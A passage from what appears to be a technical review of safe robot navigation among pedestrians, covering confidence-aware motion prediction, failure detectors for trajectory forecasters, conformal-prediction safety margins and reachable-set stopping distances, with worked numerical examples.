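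A replayed recording of a person also follows the same path whatever the drone does, so the experiment could not include interaction-driven shift. The method itself assumes that people don't react to the robot. Fisac and colleagues argue that this assumption does little harm because people who do react will tend to avoid a collision. That is reasonable for a small, slow drone, but less so for a robot that people approach out of curiosity.

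In *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2021) use Bayes' rule to estimate whether a pedestrian is aware of the danger of a collision with a driverless car and willing to help avoid it. When the limit on collision risk starts to restrict the car's plan, the car flashes its high beams and uses the pedestrian's response to update the estimate. The researchers tested this only in simulation. If the software wrongly concludes that a pedestrian is aware, the car may count on them to move out of the way.

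Fisac and colleagues' estimate of collision risk can also be too low. It uses the probability of a collision at the riskiest moment of a movement, although the probability over the whole movement can be higher. If each of ten moments carries a 0.9% risk, the planner treats the movement's risk as under 1% and accepts it, but the total could be as high as 9%. Fisac and colleagues reply that the robot keeps replanning and can abandon a movement as the risk rises, though this doesn't help once the robot has no room to stop.

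Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues developed the method further in *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance* (2020) and demonstrated it with a real quadcopter flying near a pedestrian. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) uses hardware acceleration for the method's Bayesian calculations.

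### Disagreement and novelty

Most learned forecasters have no parameter like β, so developers need another way to detect that one is out of its depth. They can train several networks separately and measure how much their forecasts differ. Such a group of networks is called an ensemble. Nayak and Eskandarian (2025), in *Prediction uncertainty-aware planning using deep ensembles and constrained trajectory optimisation*, use three networks for a robot moving among pedestrians. If network i forecasts a mean position μᵢ with variance σᵢ² along one direction, the combined variance is:

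σ² = average of the σᵢ² + variance of the μᵢ

The first term is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second, which measures disagreement between the networks, is the epistemic uncertainty. Suppose each network has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres. If their means are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 metres from the middle of the corridor, the combined standard deviation is 0.22 metres. If the means are −1, 0 and 1 metres, it is 0.84 metres.

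The networks in an ensemble may give different forecasts in an unfamiliar scene before the person does anything unexpected, which can provide an early warning. But networks trained on the same recordings can also make the same mistake. If none of the three has learned about the corridor's second door, they may all forecast that the person will walk past it.

A method that needs less computation uses a single forecasting network and scores how unusual each scene is. In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*, Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) use a network that condenses a scene into a list of numbers before forecasting. They fit a probability distribution to the lists from the training scenes, and a new scene gets a high novelty score if its numbers fall where training scenes were rare. This score misses familiar scenes that are hard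 to forecast, so they add a second network trained to predict the size of the forecasting error.

Novelty scores can be poor at detecting failure. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) tested two of them on VAD, a system that plans a car's path directly from camera images. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen failure would score higher than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance. The novelty scores reached 0.500 and 0.526. A simple monitor that used only the car's motion, driving command and planned path reached 0.900, and adding the network's internal features did not measurably improve it.

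That 0.900 mostly reflects how well the monitor predicted differences from a human driver's path. The same type of monitor reached only 0.703 for plans that would pass within a metre of a vehicle or pedestrian, a result more relevant to giving way.

A monitor that relies on the planner's own perception can also miss what the planner misses. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) tests a collision monitor of this kind. With the planner UniAD, the monitor detected only 12.5% of collisions with objects that the planner had missed.

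### Tracking forecast errors over time

Another kind of detector records the errors of any forecaster and raises an alarm when they change for the worse. Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, build on CUSUM, a method from the 1950s for detecting a change in a stream of measurements. It keeps a running score:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + ln[g(e)/f(e)])

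Here e is the latest forecast error, f(e) is its probability density when the forecaster is working normally, and g(e) is its density when the forecaster is failing. Errors typical of normal operation lower the score towards zero, and errors typical of failure raise it. The alarm goes off when the score crosses a threshold. If the corridor robot scored steps this way, each sidestep would add ln(0.125/0.01), or about 2.5.

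Forecast errors vary a lot even in normal traffic, which makes a failing forecast hard to detect. Guo and Su found that errors switch between a low and a high mode, and that the high mode accounts for 6% to 42% of them, depending on the forecaster and the recordings. An error threshold suited to a motorway can therefore cause constant false alarms downtown, so their detector estimates the current mode and adjusts its threshold.

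The detector took an average of 8.2 time steps to detect a failure when the researchers specified the errors likely to follow it, and 12.4 when they did not. The false-alarm rate was about 3.5%, which by their definition means one false alarm every 29 steps. In a separate simulation, however, they report more than 1,000 steps between false alarms.

*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) presents a newer detector that compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from normal driving, so it can detect unusual switching between modes as well as unusually large errors. With the threshold set to catch 95% of failures, it wrongly flagged 24% of normal cases on motorways, 31% in mixed city traffic and 39% in dense, unstructured city traffic, compared with 36%, 43% and 51% for the 2025 detector. Areas with many pedestrians were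 among the hardest, because the two modes overlap there and switch very often.

Shorter delays bring more false alarms. According to the theory Guo and Su use, the shortest achievable delay grows with the logarithm of the required time between false alarms. Likewise, in the corridor example, each extra sidestep the software waits for adds 0.2 seconds to the delay and makes false alarms about 100 times rarer. A developer can therefore make false alarms much rarer with a modest extra delay, but cannot remove the delay.

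These tests probably don't establish how well the detectors would work around people. Guo and Su mainly studied vehicles, and they created the failures by altering recorded paths, by about half a metre on average in the 2026 tests. Counting steps can also understate the delay, because the average error over a 4.8-second forecast can't be calculated until the 4.8 seconds have passed. A robot in a corridor would have to score the first few steps of each forecast instead.

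### Errors that would change the plan

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that ignores harmless forecasting errors, such as a car unexpectedly turning away from the driverless car's lane. It uses the planner's costs, which rise when another road user gets close or a collision becomes imminent. The forecaster samples many possible paths, and the planner calculates the cost of each. During the encounter, the monitor compares the actual cost with the predicted costs and raises an alarm if it is higher than nearly all of them. The extra calculation takes less than 0.1 milliseconds because the planner has already computed the costs.

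Farid and colleagues tested this on 2,568 forecast periods in simulated driving, after labelling the dangerous errors by hand. They compared it with three simpler monitors, among others:

| Condition for an alarm | False alarms | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|
| Cost is higher than forecast | 8.4% | 7.9% |
| Collision is possible if others move in the worst way | 23.7% | 7.2% |
| Time to collision is short | 17.3% | 13.7% |
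| Movement was improbable under the forecast | 45.9% | 24.5% |

The last row shows that surprise alone works poorly as an alarm. Even the cost-based monitor would produce more false alarms (about 210) than correct ones (about 80), because only 3.5% of the periods contained a dangerous error. The table uses the best threshold for each monitor on this test, so results elsewhere would probably be worse.

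A monitor that ignores harmless forecast errors can miss an early warning. If a pedestrian unexpectedly steps away from the robot, the planner's cost doesn't rise, but the forecast was still wrong, and the pedestrian may step back. Fisac and colleagues' method would lower its confidence in the forecast at the first step, while a cost-based monitor wouldn't respond until the cost rose. A robot could use both signals, slowing a little when confidence falls and braking when the cost rises.

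Developers can also look for harmful errors after an encounter, though this can only help the robot in later ones. *Not All Errors Are Made Equal* (2024) describes a method that finds encounters in which a wrong forecast made the robot perform worse, then retrains the forecaster on them. These encounters made up 23% of the data collected in use, and training on them worked about as well as training on all of it.

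### Alarms that come too late

An alarm is only useful if the robot can still act on it. *RESCUE* (2026) tests this for robots carrying out tasks. Its software records the robot's state at intervals during a run, then returns to each recorded state and tries the available interventions to find the last point at which each could still have saved the task. For the corridor robot, the equivalent test is whether it can stop before the person reaches its path.

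The distances below assume five observations a second, a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and a robot that starts braking only after the alarm:

| Delay before the alarm | Person walks before the alarm | Person walks before the robot has stopped |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 0.84 m |
| One observation | 0.28 m | 1.12 m |
| Two observations | 0.56 m | 1.40 m |
| 8.2 observations | 2.30 m | 3.14 m |
| 12.4 observations | 3.47 m | 4.31 m |

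The last two rows use the delays of Guo and Su's 2025 detector. These delays are long partly because the detector looks for a lasting change in the forecast errors rather than one person's turn. It may be useful for detecting that a robot's forecasts have become unreliable in this plaza today, but it is too slow to protect the first person who turns.

No detector can warn that a person is departing from the forecast before they show some sign of it. An ensemble or a novelty score may react in advance to an unfamiliar place, but an ordinary person in a familiar corridor gives the software nothing unusual to detect until they begin to turn. Reading head direction might reveal the turn slightly earlier, though it wouldn't help with someone who trips. Even if the alarm were instant, the 0.84 metres in the first row would remain.

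The robot can reduce the distance the person covers before it stops only by preparing before any alarm. If it has already slowed to 0.7 m/s, it stops in 0.45 seconds instead of 0.6. The person then covers 0.63 metres if the alarm is instant, or 1.19 metres if it is delayed by two observations.

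## Safety margins calculated from past forecasting errors

Even an instant alarm comes too late for some people, so it helps to keep extra room around every forecast from the start. How much room the robot needs depends on how wrong its forecasts usually are, which a developer can measure. Conformal prediction turns a record of past errors into a margin that contains a new person's path with a chosen probability. It works with any forecaster and any distribution of errors. However, new encounters must resemble the recorded ones, and the robot's use of the margin can break that condition.

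### From recorded errors to a margin

The developer starts with N recorded paths that the forecaster has not trained on. For each one, the software makes a forecast, compares it with where the person went at every step, and keeps only the largest error:

s = max over t of ‖p̂(t) − p(t)‖

It then sorts the N errors from smallest to largest. If the developer accepts a failure rate of α, the margin is the error with this rank:

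k = (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Suppose the largest errors on each of nine paths were 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.4 metres, and the developer accepts a failure rate of 20%. Then k = 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth smallest error is 0.9 metres.

This works because, if a tenth path comes from the same source, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the ten. It therefore has an 80% chance of being among the eight smallest, in which case it is no larger than 0.9 metres. The margin does not depend on how large the errors above it are, so it would still be 0.9 metres if the largest error had been 14 metres instead of 1.4.

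With 99 paths and a failure rate of 5%, k = 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. With 18 paths, k = 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, which rounds up to 19, but there are only 18 errors. A new path has a 1 in 19 chance (5.3%) of producing a larger error than all 18, so even the largest recorded error is too small a margin. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny and Dixit, 2025) sets the margin to infinity in such cases. With 19 paths, k = 19 and the margin is the largest error. A failure rate of 0.1%, to match the corridor robot's 99.9% forecast, requires at least 999 paths.

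### What the guarantee covers

The counting argument requires the errors to be exchangeable, which means that shuffling them would not change their joint probability distribution. Errors from independent paths are exchangeable if the paths come from the same mix of people, in the same place, near a robot that behaves the same way. Successive forecasts for one person violate this requirement because someone who is half a metre from the forecast position now will probably still be well away from it 0.4 seconds later. Keeping one error per path avoids this problem.

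The stated probability is an average over possible sets of recordings as well as over new people. A particular set can contain unusually small errors, which can make the margin too small. According to the formula Binny and Dixit use, a margin calculated from 99 paths at a 5% failure rate has about a one in ten chance of containing fewer than 92% of future paths. With 999 paths, there is about the same chance that it contains fewer than about 94%. The guarantee is also an average over everybody the robot meets, so the failure rate for children can be much higher than the stated rate.

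A failure here means that somebody leaves the margin, which is much more common than a collision. If a robot meets a hundred people a day and the failure rate is 5%, about five of them will leave the margin. Most of those five will turn away from the robot or be too far off to matter. But the guarantee doesn't specify what share of failures are harmless, so on its own it only shows that the collision risk in an encounter is at most 5%. That bound is too loose for the corridor's cost rule, which depended on whether the risk was above 0.2%.

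### Planning around the margin

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built such margins into a robot's planner, which adds them to the minimum distance the robot must keep from a person. If the minimum distance is 0.5 metres and the margin is 0.8 metres, the robot has to stay at least 1.3 metres from the person's forecast position at each future moment. It will then stay at least 0.5 metres from the person as long as the forecast is off by no more than 0.8 metres. In a narrow corridor, this may leave no way past, so wide margins can make a robot freeze.

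A single margin for the whole path has to be wide enough for the last step of the forecast, which makes it too wide for the first. Lindemann and colleagues calculate a separate margin for each step. To keep the total failure rate at 5% over 20 steps, they allow each step a failure rate of 0.25%. This requires at least 399 recorded paths, compared with 19 for a single margin. It also makes the margins wider than necessary, because someone outside the margin at one step is often outside it at the next, and adding up the failure rates counts this as two failures. In a simulation with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test cases (99.6%) stayed within every margin, although the target was 95%.

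*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses a compromise. The software divides each error by a typical error for that step and keeps the largest ratio. If typical errors are 0.1 metres after one second and 0.5 metres after four, and the calculated ratio is 2, the margins are 0.2 metres and 1 metre. This method needs no more paths than a single margin does.

Lindemann and colleagues also simulated a car driving through an intersection with four pedestrians. The car came closer to a pedestrian than the minimum distance in one run out of 100, against a target of at most five. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not strictly cover the planner they tested. It only holds if the planner finds a movement that respects the margins at every step, and they let the planner breach the margins with a penalty so that it would always find some movement. They also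 used the smallest of the margins calculated for different moments.

The theorem also assumes that the car's movements do not affect the pedestrians. Lindemann and colleagues argue that this is roughly true of a car that drives conservatively, but acknowledge that the assumption fails when a robot gets too close to somebody.

### Margins that change as errors arrive

A margin calculated from last month's recordings stays the same when conditions change. Dixit, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents*, recalculate it continually from the robot's own recent errors. Their software keeps a working failure rate, a, which starts at the target α. After each observation it makes this update:

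new a = a + γ × (α − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the latest error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and γ sets how fast the margin adjusts. The software then calculates the margin by ranking the stored errors as before, with a in place of α.

Suppose *a* starts at the target of 10%, γ is 0.05 and the software stores the last 30 errors. The margin is then the 28th smallest stored error. One miss lowers *a* to 5.5%, and the margin becomes the largest stored error. A second miss lowers *a* to 1%, which is too low for 30 errors to give a finite margin. Dixit and colleagues then cap the margin using a limit on how fast the obstacle can accelerate. Each error inside the margin raises *a* by half a percentage point, so it takes nine of them to undo one miss.

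The advantage of this method is that its guarantee doesn't need exchangeable errors. Over T steps, the average probability that the margin contains the actual position is at least:

1 − α − (α + γ) / (T × γ)

The guarantee holds whatever causes the errors, including people's reactions to the robot. In the example, the guaranteed rate is 89.7% over 1,000 steps but only 60% over ten steps, or four seconds. The proof covers only the forecast for the next step, although the planner also relies on forecasts for later steps.

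Dixit and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone dodging a frisbee. With a 5% target, the planner found a workable movement in 81% of 1,000 simulations, compared with 98% for a simpler method that assumes Gaussian errors. Whenever either method found a workable movement, the drone avoided the frisbee, though it kept less distance with the adaptive method. Dixit and colleagues attribute the failures to find a movement to sudden jumps in the margin, which occur when γ is too large.

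Guo and colleagues found a similar problem in simulated crowds. When conditions changed, the adaptive margins repeatedly became infinite. In tests with eight pedestrians, a planner using these margins reached its goal in 20% of runs and collided in 10%. Planners using either of two methods that kept the margins finite reached the goal in every run but collided in 20%.

CoCoNav, built by Guo and colleagues, adjusts its margins using the accumulated number of misses as well as the latest one. It guarantees that, over the long run, the share of steps in which the robot comes too close to someone is at most the target failure rate, plus a term that shrinks over time, plus the share of steps in which the software lost track of a person or had no movement it could certify. Those exceptions may be frequent in dense crowds, which would weaken the guarantee where it is most needed.

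### Why an average may not protect the next person

A method could meet a long-run guarantee of 90% by using an infinite margin for nine people out of ten and no margin for the tenth. In practice, misses tend to cluster. A margin that has been wide enough all morning can fail for several people in a row when a lecture ends and students hurry out, even though the day's average still meets the guarantee.

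An adaptive margin widens only after a forecast error exceeds it, which is too late to protect the person whose movement the robot misjudged. The delay is longest for the last steps of a forecast, because the software must wait longest to measure their errors.

The size of the effect is clear from Li, Guo and Li (2026), *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction*. They simulated people crossing a robot's route from both sides in a concentrated stream, at about 1.8 m/s. In the robot's training, people had walked between random points, and more slowly. They tested adaptive circular margins from an earlier method, which were supposed to contain 90% of positions:

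| Time into the run | Positions inside the margin | Average area of the margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 88% | 0.10 m² |
| 10 seconds | 52% | 1.07 m² |
| 20 seconds | 91% | 2.06 m² |

After ten seconds the margin had grown to ten times its earlier area, but it still missed nearly half the positions. Its coverage had recovered by 20 seconds, when many of the crossings were probably over. The software capped the radius at 1 metre, and the theorem's guarantee does not hold with such a cap, so this result does not contradict the theorem. But a robot in a building needs some cap, because it cannot move at all with an infinite margin.

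Li and colleagues improve on this by replacing the circle with an ellipse. If people are mostly further along their path than forecast, the errors lie along the direction of walking, and a circle wide enough to contain them wastes space on either side of the path. After ten seconds, their ellipses contained 74% of positions with about half the circle's area. The share of runs with a collision fell from 25.5% to 21.4%. That is still about ten times the 2.2% they measured with crowds like those in training, so better-shaped margins reversed only a small part of the increase in collisions caused by the change in the crowd's flow and speed.

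### When a smaller margin changes how people walk

Suppose a developer records 99 people in the corridor while the robot keeps 2 metres away from everybody. Most people ignore the robot, so the forecasts are good, and a margin of 0.8 metres is calculated to contain 95% of paths. When the planner uses that margin, the robot passes people more closely and at higher speed. More people now react to it, the forecasting errors grow, and 0.8 metres no longer contains 95% of paths.

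The developer could record another 99 people and calculate a new margin of, say, 1.1 metres. But the robot would then keep further away, and people would go back to ignoring it. The new recordings would be out of date as well, because each set shows how people responded to the robot's previous behaviour.

This is interaction-driven shift, and ordinary conformal prediction cannot handle it because the old and new errors are not exchangeable. An adaptive margin will eventually widen in response to the larger errors, but only after people have moved outside it. To prevent those misses, the developer needs to estimate how much a change in the robot's behaviour could affect people before making the change.

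### Starting wide and narrowing in rounds

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, propose a method that makes this estimate. It works in rounds:

1. The developer chooses a starting margin wide enough to be safe.
2. The planner computes a movement that respects the margin. The robot repeats this movement many times, and the software records how people move around it.
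3. The software calculates a new margin from the largest error on each recorded path.
4. It adds an allowance for how far the robot's next plan could change people's movement.
5. The planner computes a new movement with the enlarged margin, and the next round begins.

The calculation in steps 3 and 4 is:

next margin = recalculated margin + β × policy change

The policy change is the largest difference between the old and new commands to the robot at any moment. β is the most a person's path could shift per unit of that change. Suppose the recalculated margin is 0.8 metres, the new plan changes the robot's speed by up to 0.6 m/s, and β is 0.5 metres per m/s. The next margin is then 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1 metres.

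There is a circularity in this, because the policy change depends on the new plan and the new plan depends on the margin. The software can solve it by trying different margins, computing a plan for each, and choosing the smallest margin that covers its own allowance. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also derive a shortcut for planners whose plans change smoothly with the margin. Let r be the current margin, q the recalculated one, and κ the furthest that a person's path could shift for each metre of change in the margin. If q is smaller than r:

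next margin = (q + κ × r) / (1 + κ)

With a starting margin of 2 metres, q = 0.8 and κ = 0.25, the next margin is 1.04 metres. If q stays at 0.8 in later recordings, the following two margins are 0.85 and 0.81 metres. The allowance shrinks because each round changes the robot's behaviour less than the one before. If people start reacting more strongly and q rises above the current margin, a similar formula widens the margin to more than q. For example, if the current margin is 0.9 metres and q is 1.2, the next margin is 1.3 metres.

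Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated a car and a pedestrian, with 1,000 runs in each round, and aimed to keep 90% of the pedestrian's paths inside the safety margin. The margin narrowed from its starting value to about 0.78 metres, and at least 90% of the paths stayed inside it throughout. When they recalculated the margin without the allowance, almost none of the paths stayed inside it in the early rounds, though the share recovered once the margin had settled. A margin calculated from pedestrians who did not react to the car was only 0.54 metres, and almost all paths left it.

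These results show that the allowance can keep a margin valid, but they are weaker evidence that it prevents collisions. The simulated pedestrian reacted only by moving away from the car, so when it left the margin, it was usually getting further from danger. In a second simulation, a small drone flew among five others. The margin narrowed from 8 metres to about 1, but the drone never collided under any of the methods, including those that ignored interaction-driven shift. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues attribute this to the other drones, which had learned to avoid collisions.

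### Whether the assumptions hold around people

The guarantee requires a starting margin that the developer already knows to be safe. In a plaza, 3 metres may be reasonable. In a corridor 2 metres wide, a robot with that margin has to stand still or wait outside. The first recordings are then of people walking past a parked robot, and the first plan in which the robot moves is a large change. Going from standstill to 0.6 m/s adds 0.3 metres to the margin if β is 0.5. That increase is acceptable, but only if the developer's value for β is correct.

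No study of real pedestrians supports the 0.5 in this example, and people may not react in proportion. Somebody who tolerated the robot at 0.6 m/s might jump half a metre aside when it passes at 0.7 m/s, but the formula allows only 5 centimetres for that change in speed. A larger β would help, but no finite β can describe a sudden jump in response to an arbitrarily small change.

A β that the developer can prove safe may also be too large to be useful, because the proof has to allow for reactions that build up over time. If a deviation can grow by 10% in each tenth of a second, it can grow 117-fold in five seconds. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow developers to estimate β from data instead. The guarantee then depends on that estimate, which may be too low if the data come from a cautious robot, because strong reactions are rare in such recordings.

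Another obstacle is the number of runs the method needs. To be 95% confident that the margin is wide enough in a given round, the method uses a larger error than usual, the 939th smallest of 1,000 instead of the 901st. This correction requires at least 150 runs in every round for a failure rate of 10%, and nearly 15,000 for 1%. This is probably the easiest of the problems to fix, because the correction uses a loose formula. The more exact formula that Binny and Dixit use would reduce the 15,000 runs to about 300.

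Making the runs comparable is harder. Within a round, the robot has to carry out the same sequence of commands in every run, without adjusting to the person in front of it, whereas most robots replan several times a second. People's behavior should also change between rounds only in response to the robot's new plan. In a hospital or an office, the same staff would meet the robot every day and get used to it. By the fifth round, their reactions might depend more on familiarity than on the size of the margin.

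Even without the proof, a developer who can't establish β could still sensibly change the robot's behaviour in small steps and measure people's movement again before each one.

### Starting with no margin

Binny and Dixit also recalculate the margin in rounds, but they start with no margin. After each round they combine the old and new margins, giving the new one a weight of 80% or 90% to prevent large swings, and stop when the margin barely changes. In one version they also retrain the forecaster each round so that it can learn from the reactions it mispredicted.

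They tested this with simulated vehicles that react to one another. In the test with two vehicles, only one used a margin, and the target was for at most 15% of positions to fall outside it. In the test with three, all of them used margins, and the target was at most 10%.

| Vehicles | Margin | Positions outside the margin | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | None | – | 43% | 57% |
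| Two | Calculated once | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Recalculated | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Recalculated, forecaster retrained | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | Calculated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three | Recalculated | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Recalculated, forecaster retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

When people or vehicles change how they move in response to a robot, a margin calculated from earlier errors can become too wide or too narrow. With two vehicles, a margin calculated only once contained almost every position, and the vehicle sometimes got stuck or made long detours. With three vehicles, a margin calculated the same way missed four times as many positions as intended.

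With two vehicles, recalculating the margin mainly let the vehicle reach its goal more often, but it had one to three collisions in 200 runs, compared with none under the wider margin. With three vehicles, recalculation alone reduced collisions but not the number of failed runs, and most of the benefit came from also retraining the forecaster.

The margins may also fail to settle, and Binny and Dixit's guarantee applies only once they have. Binny and Dixit report that, with three vehicles and no retraining, they stopped the process after four rounds, and that the margins began to change again if they ran more rounds.

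A more serious objection to using this method around people is that the robot drives the first round with no margin, which led to collisions in 43% of the two-vehicle tests. A developer could run that round in simulation, but the simulated people would have to react as real ones do. The method of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues is better suited to real encounters because it starts with a wide margin and has a guarantee for every round. It could also include the retraining, which they say would need only minor changes.

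### Margins for changed surroundings

People's movement also changes for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as crowding or poor visibility. Rahaman and colleagues calculate a margin for the robot's current conditions. They assume the robot can measure a quantity that reflects these changes, such as traffic density. They train a generative model to produce artificial forecasting errors for any value of that quantity. During use, the robot measures the quantity, generates several hundred errors, and ranks them as it would recorded errors.

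Artificial errors may be smaller than real ones, so the method widens the margin according to how much the two could differ. This technique, called robust conformal prediction, keeps its guarantee as long as the difference is no larger than a stated size. The developer has to estimate that size from real data. If there are none for the current conditions, the method uses data from the most similar conditions available.

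Rahaman and colleagues tested it in a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. They created ten environments in which the agents drifted sideways by different amounts, trained the generative model on five, and kept five for testing. The robot estimated the conditions from the agents' average sideways speed. When it planned only once, it failed often with margins from the original environment and with some margins based on artificial errors alone. With the robust allowance, the robot was almost always safe, and the margins met their 90% target in all ten environments. Replanning at every step prevented many collisions even when the margins were too narrow.

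The five test environments lay between or next to the training ones, so the results are weak evidence of how the method performs in more unusual conditions. The method also cannot respond to a change that the robot does not measure. If people in the corridor start using a second door, a robot that measures only crowd density would not detect the change, though one that measures their average sideways speed might.

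Generating the errors also slows planning, from 42 milliseconds without them to as much as half a second with 500 to 1,000 of them. The corridor robot travels 50 centimetres in half a second, which is more than its stopping distance, so it would need to update its margins less often than its plan.

Rahaman and colleagues leave people's reactions to the robot for future work, while Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues allow for those reactions but not for a change in the surroundings. A robot moved from a quiet corridor to a busy lobby would face both the reactions and the change. Adding the two allowances together might be safe, but could easily make the margin too wide for the lobby.

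### Tests with real people

The evidence for these methods comes almost entirely from simulation. Five of the seven papers used only simulated people, vehicles or drones. Guo and colleagues ran CoCoNav on a four-legged robot, and Li and colleagues ran their system on a small wheeled one. These demonstrations show that the software can run on a real machine, but neither paper reports how often people left the margins or how close the robots came to people.

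Simulated people may be too cooperative. Rahaman and colleagues, and Lindemann and colleagues in their first test, used a simulator in which everyone shares the work of avoiding collisions. In the block-carrying experiment in Ann Arbor and Toulouse, people did less of that work than the robot.

Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that their margins do not account for errors in locating people and the robot itself. The margins leave out anyone the software never detects, as does a calibration test on the robot's own tracks.

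A trial with real people would need about 460 independent encounters to measure how often a 95% margin holds, to within two percentage points. The developer would have to repeat the trial each time the margin changed the robot's behaviour, and count people meeting the robot for the first time separately from those who see it every day.

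## Keeping a safe stop available whatever the person does

A margin calculated from past errors protects people who move roughly as earlier people did. To protect everyone else, the robot's software can ignore the forecast and calculate everywhere a person could physically reach before the robot stops. If the robot always stays far enough away to stop before entering that area, it can stop in time even when the forecast is completely wrong. But it also slows for many people who were never going to come near it, and several groups have tried to reduce that excess caution without losing the protection.

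### Where the person could get to

A forward reachable set contains every position a person could occupy within a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration. With a speed limit alone, it is a circle around the person:

radius = maximum speed × time

A person moving at up to 1.6 m/s could be anywhere within 0.96 metres of their starting point after 0.6 seconds, and anywhere within 7.7 metres after 4.8 seconds, the usual forecast period. A robot that had to stay out of the larger circle could not share a corridor with anyone.

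A limit on acceleration makes the set smaller, because people cannot reverse direction instantly. Suppose someone is walking at 1.4 m/s and can accelerate at up to 3 m/s² in any direction. After 0.6 seconds they must be within ½ × 3 × 0.6² = 0.54 metres of a point 0.84 metres ahead of where they were.

This protection holds only while people move within the assumed limits. Limits based on walking or running don't cover a case Maxwell mentions from 2023, in which a driverless Cruise car struck and dragged a pedestrian after a human-driven car had knocked the person into its path.

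### How much room a stop takes

In the worst case, the person walks straight at the robot while the robot is driving straight at them. The room the robot needs is the distance the person covers until it has stopped, plus the robot's own stopping distance. If the person's maximum speed is w, the robot's speed v, its reaction time t and its braking a, then:

separation = w × (t + v/a) + v·t + v²/(2a)

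For the corridor robot, this gives:

1.6 × 0.6 + 0.10 + 0.25 = 1.31 metres

The person accounts for most of that distance, and for an even larger share when the robot is slow:

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Person covers | Robot covers | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.60 s | 0.96 m | 0.35 m | 1.31 m |
| 0.7 m/s | 0.45 s | 0.72 m | 0.19 m | 0.91 m |
| 0.3 m/s | 0.25 s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.45 m |

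Delays in the software are therefore expensive. Another tenth of a second of reaction time adds 0.26 metres at full speed.

These figures treat the person as a point. If the tracking software reports the middle of the body, an outstretched arm might reach 0.8 metres further, and the reported position might be off by 0.1 metres. Allowing for both raises the separation needed at full speed to 2.21 metres. The figures also assume that the person moves at 1.6 m/s. For a child running at 3 m/s, the robot needs 2.15 metres before any allowance for reach or tracking error.

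Safety standards for industrial robots use the same calculation, called speed and separation monitoring. The 2016 specification ISO/TS 15066 adds up the person's movement, the robot's movement while it reacts and brakes, an allowance for how far a body part can intrude before the sensors detect it, and the position errors of both person and robot. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the specification uses 1.6 m/s. That is reasonable for adults working in a factory, but a robot in a shopping centre will meet running children, who can move faster.

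A robot also needs room when it passes someone, even though it isn't driving towards them. If the gap between them is 0.7 metres, a person who steps sideways at 1.6 m/s reaches the robot in 0.44 seconds, before it can stop from 1 m/s. To stop in time, the robot would have to pass at about 0.67 m/s, and slower still to allow for the person's reach.

### When it is too late to stop

A planner that keeps the robot out of the forward reachable set for the next 4.8 seconds assumes, in effect, that the robot will carry on with its plan whatever the person does, even though it could brake later if necessary. In *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2021) point out that ignoring this option makes forward methods too conservative, especially when the robot and the person are close together.

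A backward reachable set takes the robot's later reactions into account. It contains the situations from which the robot can no longer be sure of avoiding contact, even if it does the best it can from now on. To find it, the software gives each situation x a value V, working backwards from contact:

V(x) = min { g(x), max over the robot's actions of [min over the person's actions of V(next situation)] }

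Here g(x) is the distance left before the robot and the person touch, and it is negative once they collide. The inner minimum corresponds to the person's most dangerous movement, and the maximum corresponds to the robot's best response to it. Situations with a negative V belong to the backward reachable set.

Suppose the corridor robot and a person are 3 metres apart and heading towards each other, the robot at 1 m/s and the person at 1.6 m/s. They could meet in 1.15 seconds, so a forward method rejects the robot's plan. A backward method accepts it for now, because the robot can wait until they are 1.31 metres apart before braking.

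The separation formula is enough for straight-line braking. Steering makes the calculation much larger, because the software has to cover every combination of position, direction and speed. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Deception Game* that exact methods have traditionally been impractical beyond five continuous variables. One robot and one walking person can already require five. Neural networks can approximate the solution for larger problems, but the guarantee then depends on how accurate the approximation is.

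### A filter around the planner

A robot can follow its forecast instead of always planning for the worst case, as long as a safe stop remains available. A separate safety filter can override the planner when the next step would make a safe stop impossible.

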